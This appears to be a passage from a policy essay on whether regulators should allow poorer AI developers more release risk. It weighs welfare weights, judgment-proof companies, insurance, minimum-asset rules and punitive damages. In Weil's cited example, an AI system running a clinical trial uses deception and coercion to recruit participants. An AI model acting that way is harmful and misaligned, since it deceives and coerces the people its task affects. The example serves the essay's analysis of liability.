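| Developer's gain, every dollar equal | $10 million | $10 million |
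| Developer's gain, log weights | $9,531 | $100 |
| Developer's and users' gains, log weights | about $5,009,500 | about $5,000,100 |

In the last row the two limits differ by only 0.2%, because almost all of the welfare goes to users, and buying from a small company doesn't make them poorer. If the users had $10,000 each, their $5 million of benefits would justify about $50 million of expected harm to people with $100,000 each. That is a good reason to release a model that helps poor people, but it applies equally to a rich developer that serves them.

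Some of the smaller developer's $10 million may also come from a competitor. Arlen points out that profit a company loses to a rival with a cheaper product is not a cost to society. By the same reasoning, profit that the smaller developer takes from the larger one is not a gain to society. In dollars, the transfer adds up to zero. With log weights, it adds up to 0.0953 − 0.0010 = 0.0943, which is 99% of the weighted gain if the smaller developer had created $10 million of new value. The weights could therefore justify nearly as much harm from a release that produced nothing useful as from one that did.

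A small company's release can benefit the public in ways that a rival's would not, for instance by forcing prices down. But those benefits go to users, and a regulator can count them in ordinary dollars without knowing the developer's assets.

### The economists' reply

Economists have debated a similar argument for more than thirty years. In *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?*, Arlen (1992) considered whether the law should require richer injurers to take more care, meaning to put more money or effort into preventing harm to others. In her model, people differ only in wealth, and each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Total welfare is then highest if the rich spend more on care, because each dollar they spend matters less to them.

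On the log scale, a $1 million safeguard is a loss of 0.01 for the smaller developer and 0.0001 for the larger one. The larger developer should therefore buy it even if it prevents only a hundredth of the harm that would justify the smaller one buying it.

Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson responded in *Defining Efficient Care* (1995) that, as Franzoni explains it, Arlen's result comes from a measure of welfare that rewards any transfer of money from rich to poor. If the goal is only Pareto efficiency, meaning that no change could benefit one party without hurting another, wealth stops mattering, provided both sides can buy insurance at no extra cost.

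Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent $3 million of expected harm, and a regulator lets the smaller developer skip it because the company is short of money. If the public instead paid the developer $2 million to install the safeguard, both would be $1 million better off than if the developer had skipped it. The developer would have $1 million left after buying the safeguard, and the public would avoid $3 million of expected harm for $2 million. Letting the company impose more risk is therefore a wasteful way to help it. Whenever a safeguard prevents more harm than it costs, some payment would leave both sides better off, whatever the developer's wealth.

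A negligence rule makes injurers pay only if they took too little care. According to Arlen, Miceli and Segerson agree that the care required under this rule should vary with wealth if liability law is the only tool for raising total welfare. Strict liability makes injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, and under that rule Miceli and Segerson conclude that wealth should affect neither care nor compensation. A risk limit on AI releases resembles a negligence standard, because a developer that stays within it has met its duty. So the part of Arlen's argument that Miceli and Segerson accept could apply to AI, but only if governments had no better way to help poorer companies or their owners.

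#### What insurance changes

Insurance removes the link between a person's wealth and the price they put on a risk. In Franzoni's example, someone faces a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would cost them $50,000. Fair insurance, priced at the expected payout, would cost $500 whether that person was rich or poor, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth $500 to them in either case.

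Franzoni calculates that an uninsured person with an income of $70,000 and a γ of 0.3 would value the precaution at $583. The same formula gives $532 for someone with an income of $140,000. So the injurer should take more care when the people exposed are poorer. The injurer's income does not appear in Franzoni's formula for the required standard, because the injurer faces a known cost of care and no risk.

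Real insurance is not fair in this sense. Franzoni notes that administration takes up 30% to 40% of premiums in most markets, so people buy only partial cover. He finds that their wealth is still irrelevant as long as they buy some, and that the required standard then depends on the cost of precautions, the harm they prevent and the insurer's markup. If the markup is 30% of the expected payout, each dollar of expected harm avoided is worth $1.30, and a regulator should apply that figure to both developers. But if insurance is so expensive that people buy none, their wealth matters again.

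Franzoni considers only financial harm that money can fully repair. Money cannot bring back a life, and insurers may not offer affordable cover for an AI-enabled attack that hits millions of people on the same day. The result therefore applies better to fraud than to catastrophe. Still, where the result fails, the relevant wealth is that of the people exposed, and their poverty is a reason to be stricter with every developer.

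#### Redistributing through taxes

The reply also assumes that somebody else deals with inequality. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 for using the income tax to reduce it. A tax on high incomes discourages some work, but a legal rule that takes the same amount from the rich does too, and it also distorts the behaviour it is supposed to control. In the example of the two developers, a wealth-based limit would lead to too little safety at one company or too much at the other, with no offsetting advantage over a tax.

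Income tax is also better targeted, because it depends on what the founder and investors earn, while a concession to a small company helps its owners even if they are billionaires.

Some economists have challenged Kaplow and Shavell. In Arlen's account, Chris Sanchirico argued in 1997 that legal rules may need to take equality into account even when taxes are ideal, for example if wealthy people are more cautious than others or if people with high incomes cause more accidents. He also asked whether legislators or judges are more likely to adopt a sensible policy. Christine Jolls argued in 1998 that people are often overoptimistic about uncertain events, so the remote prospect of paying higher damages may discourage them less than a tax they are sure to pay. Arlen considers this an open question that needs more research.

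Both objections are about how individuals choose to work and take care, and it is hard to see how they would apply to a company deciding on a release. Even if they did, they would not show that a company's assets are a good measure of who needs help.

A more serious objection is that in practice nobody makes the payments that would leave everyone better off. Taxes redistribute only part of the difference between rich and poor, and the public rarely pays a start-up to install safeguards. If a regulator relaxes a limit, the people exposed bear more risk without compensation. It is then reasonable to give more weight to the poor's gains and losses. But most of the people exposed to a widely available model would be poorer than the investors in either the richer or the poorer developer, so incomplete redistribution mainly supports strict limits for both.

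Arlen herself did not recommend that courts tie damages to wealth. She thought this would discourage people from building wealth and be expensive to administer. An AI regulator would face both problems. It would have to value private companies, and a rich developer might try to release its riskiest models through a poor subsidiary.

### When a new rule takes companies by surprise

A better argument for being lenient with some small developers doesn't use welfare weights. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2014) studies companies and individuals who face a risk that the law will change. In his model, regulators may discover that an activity is harmful and impose a safety standard. Those engaged in the activity are risk-averse and can't insure against the cost of complying.

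Insurance against changes in the law hardly exists, and Shavell suggests that this is partly because a new law affects everyone at once. An insurer offering $1 billion of cover against a change in the law would need to hold the full $1 billion in reserve, but it would need only $12 million for the same amount of cover against car theft if each car had a 1% risk of being stolen.

The usual efficient standard minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Shavell shows that the best standard in his model is lower. Near the efficient level, spending slightly less on care saves about as much as it adds in expected harm, but it also reduces an uninsurable risk, which risk-averse people value.

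Suppose there is a 50% chance that regulators will require safeguards for a certain kind of model. Without safeguards, releases would cause $201 million of expected harm, and each $10 million spent cuts the remaining harm by 63%. The usual efficient standard is then $30 million of spending. If the developer has log utility and compensates the public in advance for the remaining expected harm, the best standard is about $28.4 million for the smaller developer and only $15,000 below $30 million for the larger one.

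On these figures, Shavell's result favours the smaller developer by about 5%. This comparison extends his model, in which all injurers are alike, but he makes a similar distinction in his closing comments. He would support a substantial reduction for individuals who face large legal risks and essentially none for publicly held firms that face a modest change in workplace safety rules.

The difference comes from the owners' ability to spread their risk, which doesn't always increase with company size. A family with all its money in a $1 billion developer might have a stronger claim than a $100 million start-up in a large venture fund's portfolio. Shavell chose his test so that a lower standard could not count as an improvement merely because it moved money from victims to injurers. His result therefore doesn't cover a developer that gets the lower standard without compensating victims for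 the additional harm.

The result also depends on the rule being unexpected. Shavell showed in 1982 that if companies know beforehand that a rule will apply to them, the best standard is simply the efficient one, because compliance is then a predictable cost of doing business. This supports giving existing small developers longer to comply with an unexpected rule, but not a permanently weaker standard for companies that enter the market after the rule is in place.

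A government could also pay for compliance. Shavell says fully compensating companies for the cost of meeting a new standard might achieve the ideal outcome, since companies would bear no risk and regulators would have no reason to lower the standard. His example is filling stations that have to replace their petrol tanks. For AI, a government could pay for the smaller developer's security instead of letting it release a poorly protected model.

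### Poor societies and poor developers

A poor society may have good reasons to accept more risk than a rich one, but it doesn't follow that a poor company may do the same. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers the clearest version of the argument about societies. Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so society only chooses how many years' worth of AI to use.

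The answer depends on how many years of consumption a year of life is worth. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so the ratio is currently about 6. Society should continue until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10% / 1% = 10.

With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly with income that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and means accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, so society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the accepted chance of extinction is 4%. If γ is 3, the accepted chance is 2%.

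Doubling the annual risk to 2% lowers the target from 10 to 5. That is below the current value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even with log utility. Jones calls the two annual risks "completely made up", and the conclusions are very sensitive to them.

Log utility ruled out any chance of losing everything in the release gamble, but it leads to such reckless choices here because Jones assigns death a fixed utility of zero, while the utility of consumption can rise without limit. If γ is greater than 1, even infinite consumption has finite utility, and society becomes much more cautious.

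Better health can reverse this. In a second version of the model, with a one-off risk and γ at 2, Jones finds that society should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth, but up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Neither version allows for spending on safety or waiting until the risk is lower.

Jones observes that poor people would be more willing to take such gambles. For example, with γ at 2 and an annual risk of 2%, his formula implies that a society consuming half as much as the United States should use the AI for about 5.4 years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American would refuse to start.

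The original argument can get little more support than this. Jones describes people who both receive the gains and face the danger, and poor people may have good reason to risk their own lives for a higher income. But when a small company in a rich country releases a dangerous model, most of the people it endangers are not poor and will not share in the company's profits.

In *Social Wealth and Optimal Care*, Dari-Mattiacci and Langlais (2008) distinguish a society's wealth from the wealth of its members. They imagine a planner who can choose the level of care and also move money between injurers and victims, whether or not an accident happens. The planner divides the money so that an extra dollar is equally valuable to both. The best level of care then depends only on total wealth, not on who was rich at the start. Two equally rich countries should therefore spend the same amount on care,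 even if one is much more unequal.

They acknowledge that the distribution of wealth can matter when there is no separate way to redistribute it, as Arlen found, and Miceli and Segerson too. So their model doesn't settle what to do when redistribution is incomplete, but it shows that the total and its distribution are different questions.

Greater total wealth also doesn't always call for more care. Dari-Mattiacci and Langlais find that care should rise with wealth if society can tolerate more financial risk after an accident than without one, and fall if it can tolerate less. With log utility, tolerance for risk rises with wealth, and people have more wealth when no accident has happened, so a richer society should spend less on care.

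The apparent contradiction with Jones arises because the two models treat care differently. In Dari-Mattiacci and Langlais's model, accidents can kill or injure people, but care reduces only the financial part of the loss, which a rich society can absorb more easily. In Jones's model, using less AI directly lowers the chance that people die, and people value their lives more when they are rich. Jones's model is the better guide to a release that could kill people, and Dari-Mattiacci and Langlais's is the better guide to one whose damage is mostly financial.

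Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write in *Existential Risk and Growth* that "safety is a luxury". They take the idea that people buy more safety as they get richer and apply it to a whole civilisation over time. In their main model, new technology raises both potential consumption and the risk of catastrophe, and a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. In one simple case, the risk is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by the square of the share of potential consumption that society uses. If technology quadruples, society can halve that share, consume twice as much as before and face the same risk.

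A planner may want to go further and reduce the risk. When people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner accepts more danger. As people get richer, each further gain matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner accepts less. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the risk rises and then falls, and civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, unless policy fails badly or the speed of progress is itself dangerous.

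The planner in this model chooses on behalf of everyone who would benefit and everyone who might die, but a developer doesn't. The $10 billion company may be able to afford more safety, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so being rich does not give it the planner's reasons to be careful. And if it and the $100 million company release their models in the same country, the people there have the same incomes and put the same value on their lives in either case, so the "safety is a luxury" argument supports the same limit for both companies.

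Dari-Mattiacci and Langlais ask whether developing countries should adopt the safety standards of richer ones. A poorer country might reasonably choose a different standard for a factory whose accidents harm only its neighbours. But a developer that publishes a model's weights in a poor country also puts people in rich countries at risk, and they would want the stricter limit.

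## Developers too poor to pay for the harm they cause

A court can order a developer to pay for the harm a release does to other people, but it can't collect more than the developer owns. If a company with $20 million causes $90 million of damage, it pays at most $20 million, and the victims bear the rest. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it could cause more harm than it can pay for, even if it has some money.

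Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause engage in too many risky activities and take too little care when they do. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because an accident could never cost the company more than $100 million.

The same problem arises with the release that either earns $10 million or does $90 million of damage. A risk-neutral developer that had to pay for all the damage would accept a risk of up to 10%. If it has only $20 million to lose, its limit is

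p ≤ 10 / (10 + 20) = 33%.

At that risk, the expected harm is $30 million, and the developer expects to pay less than $7 million of it. A developer with $50 million would accept a 17% risk, and one with $1 million would accept 91%. Above $90 million, extra wealth doesn't change the risk a developer would accept.

Log utility made a poorer company more cautious when the developer bore the whole loss itself. Here a poorer company will take more risk, because other people bear whatever it can't pay. The prospect of losing future profits can still restrain it. If the developer with $20 million also stood to lose $70 million in future profits, it would return to the 10% limit.

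### When the harm is more than anyone can pay

A large enough catastrophe makes every developer judgment-proof. If a cyberattack costs the public $20 billion, a developer with $100 million can pay 0.5% of the damage and one with $10 billion can pay half. If the damage is $1 trillion, the smaller developer can pay 0.01% and the larger 1%, so the victims go almost entirely uncompensated whichever company was responsible.

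The table shows the risk each developer would accept for a gain of $10 million if it were risk-neutral.

| Harm | Limit if the developer could pay in full | Developer with $100 million | Developer with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.001% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The richer company is still much more careful, since it has 100 times as much to lose. But for the trillion-dollar catastrophe, even the highest risk it would accept is 100 times too high. If it also stood to gain 100 times as much from its release ($1 billion), it would accept the same 9.1% risk as the poorer company.

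Liability can therefore work fairly well for moderate harms but fail for the worst ones. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is a serious gap because he expects most of the harm from AI to come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

### How a softer standard can produce more care

Suppose a developer with $20 million can choose between three levels of care before a release that might do $90 million of damage. As in Shavell's model, the cost of care is the money value of the developer's effort, so it doesn't reduce the assets that victims can collect. The last column adds this cost to the developer's expected loss if it has to pay whenever harm occurs.

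| Care | Cost of care | Risk of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | $27 million | $27 million | $6 million |
| Partial | $5 million | 10% | $9 million | $14 million | $7 million |
| Full | $8 million | 2% | $1.8 million | $9.8 million | $8.4 million |

Full care is best for society, but under strict liability this developer would take none. A negligence rule gives it a stronger reason to be careful, because a developer that meets the required standard pays no damages even if an accident happens. Shavell found that this makes negligence the better rule for some companies that can't pay in full. But if the law requires full care here, complying costs the developer $8 million, while taking no care costs an expected $6 million, so it still takes no care.

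Now suppose the law requires only partial care. Complying costs $5 million, which is less than $6 million, so the developer complies. The weaker standard cuts expected harm from $27 million to $9 million.

Ganuza and Gomez (2003) prove in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* that the best standard for a company that may be unable to pay is the efficient level of care or the highest level the company would actually comply with, whichever is lower. In one of their examples, a company with assets of 2 could cause harm of 10. The usual standard leads to a 50% chance of an accident, and the lower standard reduces it to 18%. The efficient level of care would reduce it to 10%.

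In the release example, the softer standard helps only a narrow range of companies:

| Developer's assets | Care if the law requires full care | Care if the law requires partial care |
|---|---|---|
| Below $16.7 million | None | None |
| $16.7 million to $25 million | None | Partial |
| $25 million to $30 million | Partial | Partial |
| Above $30 million | Full | Partial |

Requiring only partial care from everyone would save society $13 million for each developer in the second row and cost it $4.2 million for each one in the last row. The best single standard therefore depends on how many companies there are of each kind, and it isn't always higher for a richer population. Ganuza and Gomez compare a population in which 70% of people have middling wealth with a poorer one in which 74% have very little. A quarter of each population is rich. The richer population should have the lower standard,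 because a lower standard gets its large middle group to comply. The poorer population has almost nobody in the middle, so its standard can be set to suit the rich.

The example also assumes that a negligent developer pays for any accident that follows. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, consider what happens if it pays only for accidents its negligence caused. Partial care would have reduced the risk from 30% to 10%, so negligence accounts for only 20 percentage points of it. If a court could always tell which accidents partial care would have prevented, the developer's expected liability would be 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. That is less than the $5 million cost of complying, so the developer would not comply with the softer standard either.

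Courts often can't tell whether negligence caused the harm. One option is to multiply the damages by the probability that it did, which lawyers call *proportional liability*. Here the probability is two-thirds and the award would be $60 million, still more than the developer owns. The developer would again expect to lose $6 million by taking no care, so it would comply with the softer standard. Stremitzer and Tabbach favour proportional liability partly because it works better when courts demand too much care, as they may when judging with hindsight. It would probably suit cases of AI misuse, where a court would struggle to tell whether better monitoring would have caught a particular attacker.

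Two further limits make the argument for softer standards much weaker for AI developers. Ganuza and Gomez admit that their rule doesn't work if companies can choose how many assets to hold. A rich developer could put $20 million into a subsidiary, release the model through it and claim the softer standard. Ganuza and Gomez also think the rule suits individuals in everyday activities such as cycling and gardening, who are unlikely to give away their savings to lower the standard they must meet.

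The argument also applies only to penalties after harm has occurred, as Ganuza and Gomez say in a footnote. A fine, even one tied to turnover, has the same weakness as damages if the company can't pay it. But a regulator's power to block a release doesn't depend on the developer's assets. Suppose the release is worth $10 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else. If the regulator permits it only with full care, the developer spends $8 million on care and gains $2 million. The public bears $1.8 million of expected harm, so the release has a net benefit of $200,000.

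Under the softer liability standard, the developer would take more care, though only partial care, and would still release the model. The release would cost society $14 million for a gain of $10 million, so it would be better not to release the model.

Deciding whether to block a release is difficult because the regulator has to know what full care consists of and check that the developer has taken it. Shavell also notes that a company that meets a safety rule still doesn't pay for the remaining expected harm, so it may go ahead with an activity that isn't worth the risk.

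### When care costs money

Much of the care developers take costs money, such as hiring security engineers and outside testers. In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) show that when care costs money, it need not rise steadily with wealth the way it does in Shavell's model.

If a developer spends a dollar on care before an accident, victims can't collect that dollar afterwards. Care therefore costs a developer less than its full price if an accident would take everything the developer has. For example, if the chance of an accident is 50%, each dollar of care costs the developer only 50 cents on average, because half the time it would have lost that dollar to the victims anyway.

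Suppose a developer is strictly liable for an accident that would cause $90 million of harm. One safeguard costs $10 million and leaves a 50% chance of the accident, while a better one costs $20 million and leaves a 40% chance. The cheaper safeguard is slightly better for society, with a total expected cost of $55 million against $56 million. A developer with $1 billion would face the same costs and buy the cheaper one. But a developer with only $90 million could pay no more in damages than it had left after buying the safeguard. Its expected cost would be $10 million plus half of $80 million, or $50 million, with the cheaper safeguard, and $20 million plus 40% of $70 million, or $48 million, with the better one. It would therefore buy the better one, spending twice as much on safety as the richer developer.

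The discount is unlikely to matter for most releases, because it is only as large as the chance of a serious accident. If that chance is 2%, a dollar spent on care still costs the developer 98 cents.

The other reason is that lawsuits are expensive. Suppose a lawsuit would cost the developer $2 million and the victims $3 million, and the risk of an accident without care is 30%. If a developer with $6 million spends $1 million on care, it has $5 million left. Legal costs would reduce that to $3 million, which is what the victims would spend to win it, so they don't sue. The developer has spent $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $1.8 million. A developer with $10 million would have to spend $5 million to make itself not worth suing. Unless a cheaper precaution greatly reduced the risk, it would rather take no care and accept an expected loss of $3 million, so the richer developer would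 be less careful. This affects companies with little more money than a lawsuit costs, so it could matter for a tiny developer but not for one with $100 million.

### Compulsory insurance

The obvious remedy is to require developers to insure against the harm they might do, because few judgment-proof companies would buy enough insurance voluntarily. For the developer with $20 million, full care and fairly priced insurance against the $90 million harm would cost $9.8 million in total, while taking no care and going uninsured would cost an expected $6 million. Nearly 80% of the premium would pay for damage that the company would otherwise leave to its victims.

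If the law requires full cover and the insurer can see how much care the developer takes, the developer has a much stronger incentive to take care. A fair premium is $27 million with no care, $9 million with partial care and $1.8 million with full care. This developer can't afford the $27 million premium. Including the cost of care, the total is $14 million for partial care and $9.8 million for full care, so the developer takes full care.

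Compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't observe care. The premium then doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, so a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any care. The insurer would expect this and charge $27 million, and the developer with $20 million could not release its model even if it meant to be careful. Partial cover can also weaken the incentive to take care. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that paying the premium leaves a company with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at stake if the damages exceed the cover.

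A lot depends on what insurers can check. In his 1986 paper, Shavell says they can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device but may find it hard to tell how well the company trains its operators. An AI insurer could check whether a developer restricts access to its model's weights, but it would find it harder to judge how thoroughly the staff had looked for dangerous capabilities. It would also have few past claims for estimating the risk of a new model.

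A law requiring insurance would also have to specify what the policy may exclude. Suppose misuse by criminals accounts for 95% of the harmful outcomes and the insurer excludes it. The developer with $20 million then pays a small premium to cover the remaining 5% and stays judgment-proof for everything else. Its expected costs are about $6.7 million with no care, about $7 million with partial care and more than $8 million with full care, so it goes back to taking no care despite having a $90 million policy.

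Some companies also could not afford insurance for a worthwhile activity. Shavell thinks this is less of a problem for firms than for individuals, because a firm may be able to borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium. He also thinks compulsory insurance tends to be undesirable when a firm can harm only its own customers, because they will consider the risk when deciding what to buy. But AI misuse can easily harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

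### Minimum assets and parent-company liability

A government could instead allow only developers with enough money to release certain models. With a minimum of $90 million, every developer allowed to make the example release could pay for the harm. Shavell argues that the best minimum is usually lower than the full harm, because a high one excludes companies whose activities are worth the risk. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude companies that would be willing to pay the $100,000.

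Shavell also finds that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum-asset rule when insurers can observe how careful a company is. Insurance lets companies operate if they can afford the premium but not the full damages, and it gives them a reason to be careful. When insurers can't observe care, either policy may be better, because a minimum-asset rule at least doesn't weaken the incentives of the companies it allows to operate.

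Stremitzer and Tabbach offer a simple way to calculate the minimum assets a company needs before a negligence rule will make it take full care. For each lower level of care, they divide the money the company would save by the risk of an accident at that level, and the largest result is the minimum. In the release example, taking no care saves $8 million at a 30% risk, which gives $26.7 million, and partial care saves $3 million at a 10% risk, which gives $30 million. So $30 million in assets is enough to make the developer take full care, although the harm could be three times as large and the victims would then not be fully compensated.

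Kim and Koh (2019) find in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that when care reduces the size of an accident instead of its probability, it can be best to completely ban people who are judgment-proof (unable to pay in full for the harm they cause) from the activity. Some precautions in AI releases also limit the size of an accident, such as capping the number of users or keeping the ability to withdraw the model.

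Minimum-asset rules are also easy to get around unless the money stays available. A developer might have $90 million on the day of the release and spend most of it on computing power before anyone sues.

Making a parent company liable addresses the most obvious way to avoid liability. If a $10 billion developer releases a model through a subsidiary with $20 million, and only the subsidiary is liable, the group will accept a 33% risk. If the parent is liable too, the limit returns to 10%. Shavell says this improves care when the parent can see what the subsidiary is doing, and the developer of a model usually can. Extending liability to outside investors and lenders may work less well, because they know less about daily operations. Lenders would also charge more to cover their own liability, which would leave the developer with less to lose.

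These measures don't help with a start-up that has no rich parent company, and they do little about the largest catastrophes. In the discussion under his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable would raise the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting them beforehand. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for both the small harm and the expected harm of the catastrophe.

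Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit participants. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

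This could strongly affect a rich developer, but the judgment-proof problem still applies to a poor one. The developer with $10 billion could pay the $2.01 billion, while the one with $100 million could pay less than 5% of it and so would treat the punitive award as a loss of only whatever it had left.

The award also falls short if near misses are rare. Suppose only one in ten deployments this dangerous leads to a successful lawsuit over a smaller harm. The company then expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages for $2 billion of expected harm. Multiplying the award by ten would correct this in theory, but $20 billion is more than even the larger developer owns. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if companies expect few near misses. He also worries that they might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk, and he would reduce the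 punitive damages where the two risks are only weakly related.

Compulsory insurance is meant to fill part of this gap. Under Weil's plan, the required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the system only if it could get this cover at an affordable price or raise enough capital to insure itself. Both developers in the example would need the same cover for the same model, but the larger one could provide much more of it from its own assets. The smaller one's policy would have to include punitive damages, or the insurer would have little reason to care about the catastrophic risk. Weil still supported this combination in February 2026, according to the notice for a talk at Harvard College (2026).

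US law also limits punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks courts could change these rules but that legislation is more likely to work, partly because companies would know the rules before the first accident. He responds to the objection that a jury can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe by arguing that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

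Weil also wants strict liability, because negligence would only make developers adopt established safety practices, while strict liability would reward them for finding new ones. But for poorer companies, Shavell's result favours negligence. In the three-level example, a developer takes full care under strict liability only if it has at least $37.5 million, compared with $30 million under negligence. The difference is small, and Weil's argument seems stronger for a technology whose safety practices are still immature, though it is weaker for a developer with $33 million, which would take full care under negligence but only partial care under strict liability.

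Developers would escape liability for some harms no matter how rich they were. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. No court would plausibly make Meta pay for that harm, so he accepts that governments may need to regulate the release of weights directly.

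## The case for one standard for all developers

A regulator that can block a release must decide how much risk to allow, and whether the limit should be the same for a $100 million developer and a $10 billion one. The simplest argument for a single limit is that the people a release endangers deserve the same protection whatever the developer's resources. A fraud that empties someone's bank account does the same damage whichever company's model the criminal used. The victim never agreed to the risk, and the developer's shortage of money gives them no reason to accept less protection.

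### What the people exposed can object to

The damage may be the same whoever causes it, but a developer that can't pay full compensation would leave its victims with part of the loss. This gives people exposed to a release a reason to demand more protection from a poorer developer, or proof of insurance, rather than accept less.

Many of the people exposed to a model's risks also use the model, but using it counts as consent to only some of those risks. People usually count as consenting to a risk only if they know roughly how large it is and can avoid it by refusing. Users accept some risks in this sense, such as getting bad tax advice. But refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who uses it to write malware, so using it can't count as accepting that risk.

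A weaker claim is that people would agree to the risk if asked. Suppose a release gives each member of the public $50 of benefits a year and adds one in a million to their annual risk of death. If they would pay $10 to avoid a risk of that size, most would probably accept the release. This is a good argument for allowing a useful model to carry more risk than a useless one. But the calculation includes only the public's benefits and risks, so the result is the same for both developers. It also doesn't show that people who face the danger and get none of the benefit would agree.

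If imposing a risk required the real consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive a car. According to the description of a Stockholm University research project, the philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to discuss what risk means for theories of moral rights, and he thought it posed serious problems for them. One response appeals to reciprocity. The legal scholar George Fletcher, as Keren-Paz recounts in *Egalitarianism as Justification* (2003), held that an activity is wrongful when it imposes a risk that others do not impose in return. Drivers endanger each other to roughly the same degree. A developer that releases a powerful model, whatever the developer's size, endangers millions of people who do nothing comparable to it.

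It is hard to see why a developer's poverty should matter to someone who might lose their savings because of its release. People exposed to a poor developer's release can object to getting less protection than others, but people exposed to a rich developer's release have no reason to object to getting more, except as users if the extra safeguards make the product worse. The argument therefore supports a minimum standard for all developers, but doesn't show that a very rich developer may do no more than the minimum.

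### Whose attitude to risk should count

The argument also doesn't establish how strict the floor should be. Log utility based the limit on the developer's attitude to losing its own money, which is the wrong basis when other people bear the loss. The obvious alternative is to use the attitude of the people exposed to the risk, but they may disagree, and the developer may not know what they think.

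The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, separates how much a person values each outcome from how much weight they give to the bad ones. Two people who agree on every probability and on the value of every outcome can still reasonably differ in how cautious they are. Under her *Risk Principle*, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that a reasonable person could have. Her reason is that nobody could then fault the chooser for taking too big a risk.

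In her theory, a person who weighs outcomes evenly multiplies a possible gain by its probability, and a cautious person multiplies it by something smaller, such as the square of the probability. Suppose a release makes each member of the public better off by 1 unit if it goes well and worse off by 9 units if it fails. With even weights, the public should accept up to a 10% chance of failure. Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the edge of what is reasonable. Raising the probability of success to the power of 2.5 gives roughly that weight. The release is then acceptable if

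−9 + 10 × (1 − p)^2.5 ≥ 0, which means p ≤ 4.1%.

This happens to be almost the same as the smaller developer's limit under log utility when it gambled with its own money. Here the limit applies to both developers, because it is based on the public's caution rather than each developer's.

For rare disasters the correction is also about a factor of 2.5. If a failure did 99,999 units of harm instead of 9, the correction would lower the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 250,000. So the Risk Principle wouldn't ban risky releases, and Buchak considers it unreasonable to look only at the worst case. But a factor of 2.5 can reverse a close decision. In her climate example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of disaster for future people and otherwise benefit them. Strict limits on emissions cut that chance to 1% but give up the benefit. With even weights, the unrestricted policy is better for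 future people, with a value of −25 compared with −100 for strict limits. With the cautious weights it is worse, at about −764 compared with −248.

#### Objections to assuming the most cautious attitude

One objection to letting people complain about too much risk but not about too much caution is that someone might have gained a great deal from a release that never happened. Buchak defends the asymmetry with the example of a carpool. If the seatbelts in the back are broken, the driver needs everyone's permission before driving them anywhere. The driver doesn't need permission to repair the seatbelts and be late, even if it turns out that everyone would have preferred to leave on time. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this asymmetry exists.

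*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a 2022 survey of this debate, treats the missing explanation as a serious gap. Buchak has since suggested that choosing for another person is like dividing benefits among that person's possible future selves, which would explain the special concern for the ones who do badly. Buchak (2026) defended a close link of this kind in a conference talk in July. But the survey raises a problem for it. If concern for a person's unlucky future selves justifies caution, it seems to do so even when we know the person would rather gamble, but Buchak wants us to respect the person's wishes in that case.

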